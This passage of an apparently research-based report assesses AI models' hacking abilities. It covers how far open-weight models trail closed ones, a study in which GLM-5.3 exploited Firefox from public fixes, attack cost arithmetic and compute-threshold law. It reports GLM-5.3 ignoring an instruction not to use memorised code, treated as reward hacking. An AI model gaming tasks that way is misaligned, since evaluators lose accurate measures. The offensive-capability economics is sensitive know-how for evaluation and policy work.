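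AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so they don't measure how well models cope with this pressure. Irregular tests one part of that ability, avoiding detection. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate on long scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, while the rate on evasion tasks barely changed, from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. The evasion tasks are a rough measure because they come from a set of only 22 tasks of three kinds, but the results don't show that evasion improved from one generation to the next.

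Better models can still help when retries are limited, because an agent that usually succeeds on its first attempt rarely needs another. Larger budgets help less, since money can't buy another attempt on a locked account. Money can pay for practice beforehand, and Wei and colleagues expect attackers facing such targets to improve their agents offline before making their one real attempt. How much this helps depends on how closely the practice resembles the target.

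### Misleading signs of success

A checker's result can be correct but misleading about how the model found the answer. Irregular saw this when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used a version of the code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion it had already reached, so some of those runs might have succeeded without it.

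A model that has memorized a program's original code can find a planted flaw by looking for the changed line. This doesn't work for a real flaw that nobody has discovered, because the memorized code contains it too. A high score on planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability to find new ones. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop the model from using memorized code, because that code is stored in its weights.

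Using memorised code broke no rules in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward or a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Checking only the answers would have missed this.

Irregular warns that rewarding such answers during training could teach a model to ignore instructions. A related risk is that a small model copying a larger teacher's successful runs may learn to rely on remembered code without having memorized that code itself, which would make the habit useless or harmful.

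Z.AI, which develops GLM-5.3, took precautions against reward hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company tested the AI graders that scored the model during training. A grader's verdict counted only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* also describes checks for forbidden downloads during the NL2Repo benchmark. These precautions address wrong or illicit solutions, but would not necessarily catch a correct answer recalled from memory.

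Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so greater ability has not removed the problem. Larger budgets don't help, since extra attempts give a model more chances to find a shortcut. Newer test material helps more. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months. Familiarity with the older flaws may explain part of the gap, although the newer ones may also be harder.

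Misleading scores matter less to an attacker than to an evaluator. An attacker whose attack works doesn't care whether the model reasoned out the method or remembered it, but an evaluator needs to know, because an ability that depends on remembered code will not extend to unfamiliar programs.

### Slow and physical feedback

Programming feedback is fast because the thing under test is software. In biology, an experiment can take days or weeks and needs materials, equipment and usually a skilled person to carry it out. Twenty attempts made one after another take 20 minutes if each lasts a minute, but almost five months if each lasts a week. Running experiments side by side saves time, but each one still costs money, and an agent can't use the result of one to improve another that is already under way.

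The result of an experiment may also be hard to interpret. A failure may mean that the idea was wrong, that a sample was contaminated or that someone measured badly, and the experimenter often has to repeat the work to find out which. When a program fails a test, the program is usually wrong, and running it again normally gives the same result. Each experiment therefore tends to cost more and provide less information than a run of a program.

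Computer simulations can give faster feedback, but it is only as accurate as their model of the physical world. Even in software, where prediction should be easier, the agent in the SWE-World experiments fixed fewer bugs when a language model predicted the output of its commands than when it actually ran them. An agent that optimises against an inaccurate simulation can produce a design that works only in that simulation.

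Some other kinds of work, such as legal arguments and business plans, have no automatic checker, and their outcomes may depend on many things besides the quality of the work. Another model can judge the work, but judges often share the same mistakes, as Iyengar found in mathematics. An agent can revise its work in response to that judgement, but this may only make the work more persuasive to the judge.

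For these reasons, gains from feedback on coding or hacking tasks are weak evidence of what the same model could do in biology. AISI likewise says that its results on cyber tasks don't support inferences about other abilities.

More computing power doesn't make cells grow faster, so larger budgets do little to ease this limit unless they also pay for laboratories. Better models could ease it by choosing more informative experiments and wasting fewer. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for human labor, but they still have to wait for biological processes to finish.

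A model can still be harmful in a field where feedback is slow. A person can run the experiment, tell the model what went wrong and ask for advice, which gives the model feedback as fast as the person can work. A model can also help without any feedback, by explaining something its user did not know.

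## How far open models trail the frontier

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best released closed models. These open models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need data-centre hardware. There is much less evidence on models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The main estimate for these smaller models dates from 2025 and comes from tests in which a model mostly answers questions, without a feedback loop.

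### Counting a lag in months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple definition. For an open-weight model with score S and release date D,

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, falls just short of that at 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, exceeds it at 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 lags the frontier by five months.

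If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have counted as a match and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error extends about 3 points below the score, so this could easily have happened. Because the frontier advances in jumps as new models are released, a small error in an open model's score can change the estimated lag by several months.

Averaging over several models smooths out the jumps. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the same score gap can correspond to different lengths of time.

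Comparisons over time are also difficult. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the lag at three months and the gap in score at 7 points, which it likened to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the 2026 scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart. Epoch AI has evidently recalculated its index since October, so the change from 7 points to 8 doesn't show that open models fell further behind.

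A lag measures how long open models took to reach a level the frontier has already passed, not their distance from the current frontier. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, but nobody could measure its lead over GLM-5.2 in months until an open model also reached 60.

AISI gives a similar warning about its security results. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 soon caught up with the closed models from February, but that doesn't show how long an open model will take to match those from April.

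The calculation also depends on release dates, and developers often have stronger models they haven't released. As Tech Jacks Solutions points out, Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the lag behind published models. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after the release, the true lag would be seven months.

### Estimates for large open models

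For its July 2026 estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the 8 hardest normally need an expert with ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2's average success rate was about the same as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, both overall and at each level. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

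On AISI's cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which puts its lag at just under seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. V4-Pro did worse on the ranges than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks.

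AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The result on short tasks doesn't depend much on the token budget. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each, the closest matches were the same closed models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and agreed that its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI compared its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it trailed by about four months on security and six months overall. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag on security than on general ability. In October, it put the security lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the top open model, while Edwards and Emberson found a four-month lag in general ability.

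Another estimate comes from a study that measured models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. The study took some of its tasks from seven existing benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped estimate the times. It rated each model by the task length at which the model succeeded half the time, which was about 3.2 hours for the best closed models of early 2026. 4o4-ai, reposting Jack Clark's summary of the study, gives a lag of 5.7 months for the open-weight GLM-5. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the frontier models' task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals about one doubling, which suggests that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the frontier models could.

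| Source | Open model | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Security | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Security, by task length | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Security index | 6–7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading open models | General index | 4 |

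These estimates differ partly because they concern different models. Open developers also release in jumps, so an estimate made just after a strong release will be lower than one made just before it. A benchmark with more long tasks will also tend to produce a longer lag, since in AISI's results the same model trails by almost three months more on long attacks than on short tasks.

Computing budgets can have an even larger effect. When the task-length study reran GPT-5.3-Codex's failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the model's level rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress with no change to the weights. Some of the gain comes from the second chance, because the study reran only the failures. Still, a comparison that gave one model a much larger budget than the other could erase a five-month lag or triple it.

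A broad index can also hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI found in September that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of partly built IKEA furniture. A developer can catch up on one kind of work first by training hard for it.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A model can be much closer to the frontier in some areas than in others. Kimi K3 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release in July 2026, placed it far below the leading closed models on cybersecurity.

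ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Models receive a description of each flaw and earn partial credit for each stage they complete toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

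The other test was UK AISI's range The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

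UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited them to a few tests. They also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models can fully do. Customers using the public versions, which have safeguards on, would get less help.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is consistent with these results. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the tasks in the same set. On Irregular's harder set of real software targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

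The Decoder suggests that distillation (imitating a stronger model's outputs) could explain Kimi K3's weakness in security. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a developer who collected their public answers would get many good examples of programming but few of hacking.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model.

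How close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier depends heavily on the benchmark. Z.AI reported 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, while EvoLink notes that Z.AI's own table gives Mythos 5 a 78. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

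Government tests support the claim of rapid improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found it behind the leading models.

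Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the web host Donweb's blog. The difference could be due to chance, so on this test GLM-5.3 caught up in about four months.

Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 7 months gives an earlier date. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because Fasano and colleagues measured one skill and Epoch AI averaged several. That one skill may matter more to a defender if it is the one attackers lack.

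According to the Donweb post, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers can take months to adopt a new tool and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Models that fit on one card

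None of these results directly concerns small models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that even the lighter GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, eight times as many as fit on a gaming card.

In 2025 Epoch AI used four measures of ability to estimate that the best models that could run on a single gaming card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was an RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. The table shows the four measures for one small model, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

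| Measure | Small model's score | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71 | o1, with 75 | Nearly 8 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 81 | o1, with 84 | Nearly 8 months |
| LMArena (users' votes) | 1,382 | o1, with 1,398 | Nearly 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (mixed tests) | 53 | o3-mini, with 55 | 6 months |

The measures agree well, but none mainly tests an agent that runs code and responds to the results. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

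On Epoch AI's newer index, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model trailed by at least ten months. By the same method, the best open model of that winter, the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, trailed by less than six months.

That difference may have little to do with size. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model, from the same month, scored only 1.2 points more than the small one and also trailed the frontier by at least ten months. Both scores are for versions that Alibaba hosted, which may not behave exactly like the downloadable weights. The index measures general ability, so it can't show how a small model compares at hacking.

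Independent tests of newer models with 27 to 35 billion parameters are scarce. Epoch AI's data list Gemma 4 31B without a score. The CyberGym experiments tested Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B on only ten tasks, with no frontier model for comparison. The second Vienna study compared Gemma 4 31B with Claude Opus 4.7, but it included no older closed model that scored about the same as Gemma, which is needed to calculate a lag. Qwen's own results for its 27B model range from near the frontier to about 30 points behind it, so they don't support a single figure for the lag either.

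Adding two lags together gives the right total only if all the models involved had the same score on the same test. Suppose a small model matches a large open model from six months earlier, which matched a closed model from five months before its own release. The small model is not necessarily eleven months behind the closed one, because it may match the large model at writing short programs and never match it at planning long attacks.

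### A practical test on Firefox

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on real-world software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues (2026) studied the period between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. In that time, anyone can read the fix and look for the flaw it repairs, while most users are still exposed.

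For each Firefox version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. The target ran offline. A run succeeded if opening a web page in Firefox was enough to send a file from the computer to the attacker. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest run took 12 hours. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October.

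The feedback loop was essential to at least one of these attacks. The model diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that didn't work and kept revising until the attack succeeded. The setting was ideal for this trial and error because it could be reset, and the file's arrival proved that an attack had worked. Memorised answers can't explain the results, because Z.AI released GLM-5.3 before Mozilla published these fixes.

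Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building the test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would face some of these costs, while one who already had a working setup would pay closer to $1,000.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed against it. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because GLM-5.3 might succeed with better instructions, or a stronger open model might. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster.

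The study shows that an open-weight model in a feedback loop can pass a practical bar, but it provides no evidence on whether a small model could. It tested only one model, which has roughly twenty times as many parameters as a gaming card can hold. It also didn't test that model without feedback, so the results don't show how much the loop added. A small model might fail at the first step, identifying which flaw a fix repairs, or it might identify the flaw but fail to build the attack, as small models often did on the harder CyberGym tasks.

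### Whether cheap attempts can replace ability

Open models are often much cheaper to run, and a user can spend the savings on more attempts. AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
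| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the user keeps trying until one works, then

average cost per success = c / p

A cheaper model gives better value when its success rate falls by a smaller factor than its price. At AISI's prices for a range run, GLM-5.2 needs to succeed 54% as often as Opus to break even. V4-Pro needs to succeed only 1.4% as often, because a user could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

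The formula doesn't work when p is zero. V4-Pro's low price is of little use on a long attack if every run fails partway through. AISI's figures for short tasks don't show how often this happens, because they cover only tasks that both models solved every time. They show that the open models are cheaper on work they can already do, but not whether extra attempts would let them do more.

A few failures can't show whether a success rate is zero or just low. Kimi K3 produced no complete attack for any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. If all the flaws were equally hard, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. At that rate, a user who made 50 attempts at one flaw would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 5% if the success rate were 0.1%.

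Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones. At that rate, it would need nine attempts to match the 60% chance that one of the best closed models had with a single attempt. But ten attempts give only a very rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Nine attempts are also possible only against a target where the attacker can start again.

Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the automated security testing company XBOW, says that cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones if they get more time (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). Six months earlier this didn't work, because an open model would get lost on a long task. His examples include GLM-5.2 and mid-priced closed models, but nothing that fits on a gaming graphics card.

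Ziegler describes this as crossing a threshold, and the formula shows why the change can be sudden. A low price doesn't help while a model almost always fails, but once it succeeds even a few percent of the time, a price 71 times lower makes it the cheaper choice. A small increase in ability can therefore greatly expand what a user can afford to do, even if the lag barely changes.

XBOW's tests are also evidence that feedback from the target matters. Access to a running website contributed more to the models' success than access to its source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. These are closed models, and XBOW has a commercial interest in automated testing.

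Sharing information between attempts also matters. Johnson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, while a team that shared information found 266 using about four times as many tokens. That is a far larger gain than the extra tokens alone would suggest. It is uncertain whether weaker models could cooperate as well, because older Claude models coordinated badly in another Anthropic experiment.

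Human labour can cost more than computing. According to noze, the original CyberGym study got 759 crashes from its models and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws after sorting the crashes by hand, or about 84 crashes per flaw. A model that produces ten times as many crashes for the same price also creates ten times as much manual sorting, unless software can do some of it.

A small model running on a user's own graphics card is limited mainly by time. If the card handled 1,000 tokens per second, counting everything the model reads and writes, a run of 100 million tokens would take 28 hours, and seventy runs in sequence would take more than 80 days. A person with many cards or a rented server could do the runs at once, but would lose some of the advantage of running a small model cheaply at home.

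Small models do much better on shorter tasks. In the second Vienna study, the trained 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in two of ten runs at the one kind of weakness it had not practised. At that 20% success rate, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success and would cost a few cents in total. A larger model that succeeds every time would be faster and harder to notice, but the small one would probably get in too if the target machine does not react to failed attempts.

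The researchers never succeeded in attacking Chrome with the same model, even after spending roughly 100 times the cost of a successful Firefox attack.

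## What feedback does to training-compute thresholds

The main legal compute thresholds depend only on the computation used to train a model. Running a trained model in a feedback loop doesn't add to that total. For example, Epoch AI's researchers spent about $100,000 on failed attempts against Chrome, and this added nothing to GLM-5.3's training computation. Training a small model on the results of running code does add to the total, but far too little to trigger any of the current rules.

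### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10^25 of them (ten trillion trillion), the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties also apply to open-weight models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

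The EU amended the Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments in *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

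California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Under the law's text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer later applies to the model. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

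Neither law counts the computation used when people run a model. The EU's total covers computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating training data.

A separate EU rule covers people who modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they take on a developer's duties only if they change the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For someone who can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations if the model already counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. (The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23.)

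The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and Mayer Brown treated them as current in July 2026. The Commission acknowledged in them that few modifications might currently reach the one-third threshold.

### Where a small model falls

For a dense model, the guidelines give a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

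Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters. If a model of that size is trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number used in two of the Commission's worked examples, the formula gives about 7.1 × 10^24 operations. That is 71% of the EU threshold and 7% of California's.

Wei and colleagues improved an earlier Qwen model of about this size on security tasks with eight hours on an H100. The Commission puts that chip's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second, so eight hours add at most 2.8 × 10^19 operations, and fewer in practice because real workloads run below peak speed. The last row of the table uses the common estimate that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the operations needed to train on that token.

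| Computation | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.1 × 10^24 | 100% |
| EU line for modifications | 2.4 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Eight hours on an H100 | 2.8 × 10^19 | 0.0004% |
| One run of 100 million tokens | 6.6 × 10^18 | 0.0001% |

Reaching the one-third threshold would take more than 80,000 times Wei and colleagues' budget, or about $3 million at the price they paid. Most of their methods would not count toward it, because for an ordinary model the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters. Repeating attempts, allowing more steps, rewriting instructions and redesigning the workflow all leave the parameters unchanged.

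Even the training that made the largest difference in the security experiments was tiny by this measure. Normann and colleagues spent about $121 training their 4-billion-parameter model. If all of that had gone to H100 time at the same price, it would have bought about 27 hours, or at most 10^20 operations. Under the same assumption about training tokens, the one-third line for that model is about 3,000 times higher.

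A developer could push a small model over the EU threshold just by training it for longer, but could not plausibly do so by adding a feedback loop. A dense model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a gaming card, would cross the threshold after 42 trillion training tokens, only a sixth more than in the example. It would need more than 400 trillion to cross California's.

Below the training-compute threshold, the EU's AI Act requires little that concerns hacking or weapons. The developer of the 32.8-billion-parameter model would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. A free and open licence would exempt the developer from most other duties. The Act would not require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities.

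### Ord's argument about computation in use

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that computation spent while using a model can substitute for some of the computation spent training it. Earlier studies suggested that ten times more computation in use often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, turns this into a rule of thumb:

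effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra computation in use

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times its usual computation for each task and performs like one trained with 10^27. (The formula gives slightly less, about 10^26.8.) For legal purposes, the model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with ten times California's threshold.

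By the same rule, the 32.8-billion-parameter model would need only 1.6 times its usual computation to perform like a model at the EU threshold, and 44 times to perform like one at California's. Given the range in the earlier studies, the second figure could be anywhere between 14 and 200. AISI allows up to 2.5 million tokens for an attempt at a short security task. At 1,000 tokens per second, a gaming card would take about 31 hours to run 44 attempts of that length, which a patient user could wait for.

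These figures are rough, and Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula because the benefit varies greatly between tasks. It is largest when a solution is easy to check or when a task would take a person a long time. Much of programming and hacking fits this description, so a training threshold is least informative for the tasks where feedback works best.

The main limitation Ord identifies is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more computation brings no improvement. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more computation. Overcoming these plateaus takes substantial research, though Ord thought in 2025 that this research was advancing very quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model without performance levelling off.

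In the later security experiments, a larger budget gave GPT-5.3-Codex the equivalent of ten months of progress, whereas the open models in the CyberEvolver experiments soon gained little from plain repetition. On tasks with a good checker, a small model can probably perform somewhat better than expected from its training compute. But these experiments give no evidence that it could gain the full four orders of magnitude on a long attack.

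Ord also argues that a stolen or published model is worth less when an ability depends on heavy computation in use than when the developer built that ability in during training. Anyone who downloads the weights still has to pay for the computation, which makes open weights look less dangerous. The argument applies more to someone who wants to run a model at the scale of a large company than to someone with a single target, who needs only one success and can leave a graphics card running for a week.

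### Other ways below the line

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a broader objection from the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted because they ignore improvements made while a model is in use and rely on a stable relationship between training compute and ability. In Hooker's view, risk does not always rise with training compute, so a model trained with more compute may be less risky than one trained with less.

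Even without a feedback loop, a small model can score close to a recent frontier model. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests that mostly involved answering questions. Training compute depends on active parameters, and this model has only 3 billion. With the same 36 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth of the EU threshold. Better training methods had made those scores possible for a model that the threshold would not cover.

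Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways for a developer to get a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller trained model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model, or use more compute when running a model.

The current rules address much of the first three. Under the EU guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights must count the computation that went into them toward the new model's total. California's law also includes the original training when a developer modifies an earlier model. But someone who makes a small change to another company's model usually stays below the EU's one-third threshold and takes on no duties.

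A larger gap arises when a small model learns from a teacher model's outputs, because the European Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher. When checking whether the small model crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must count the computation used to generate the training examples, including discarded ones, unless the examples are publicly available. SWE-Master's results suggest that a small model can acquire much of a large model's skill this way.

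The Commission's choice is understandable. If the teacher's training compute counted, a tiny model that copied a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have a frontier-sized compute total, however little it learned. Many harmless models would then exceed the threshold.

Using more computation when running a model differs from the other three because it needs no additional training, so regulators cannot capture it by changing how they add up training compute.

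### The case for a cheap filter

Thresholds seem more useful for choosing which models to examine than for measuring danger. Testing every model would be slow and expensive, while estimating training compute takes little more than two numbers. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for ability but the most suitable criterion at present, and expects developers to estimate it before the main training run. A regulator can then arrange an examination while the developer still has time to act on the results.

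Ansari similarly considers thresholds useful for a first screening but not sufficient to govern what happens after training. Ansari also cites Pistillo and colleagues, who defend thresholds as a practical tool that needs to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

A training-compute threshold can select models that pose little risk and miss models that pose a lot. Much of the political pressure in Europe concerns the first mistake. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

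Feedback loops and small models cause training-compute thresholds to miss dangerous models, and raising the threshold would make this worse. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. If a regulator raises the threshold to keep up with frontier models, no model below it is automatically examined, however much its abilities have improved.

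The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The guidelines also list expected tool use among the information that helps the Commission judge a model's abilities when its developer disputes its classification. A feedback loop can therefore affect the Commission's judgement even though it isn't counted in the compute total.

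Designation may miss dangerous small models because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission says this level is not fixed and expects it to change as abilities increase. A small model that reaches last year's dangerous level while the frontier moves on may therefore never qualify on ability. The Commission can also designate a model for having an equivalent impact, which might cover a widely used small model, but the main test compares a model's abilities with the frontier rather than assessing whether it could do serious harm.

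California's legislators saw this problem when they wrote SB 53. They state in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may need further legislation. They left those models out for now to avoid burdening smaller companies.

### Possible repairs

Adding use-time computation to the training total would change almost nothing if the thresholds stayed where they are. One run of 100 million tokens adds about a millionth to the training total of the 32.8-billion-parameter model. A user would need more than 400,000 such runs to reach the EU threshold, which would take a single gaming card over 1,000 years. In Ord's formula, use-time computation matters because it multiplies the effect of training, which a simple sum does not capture.

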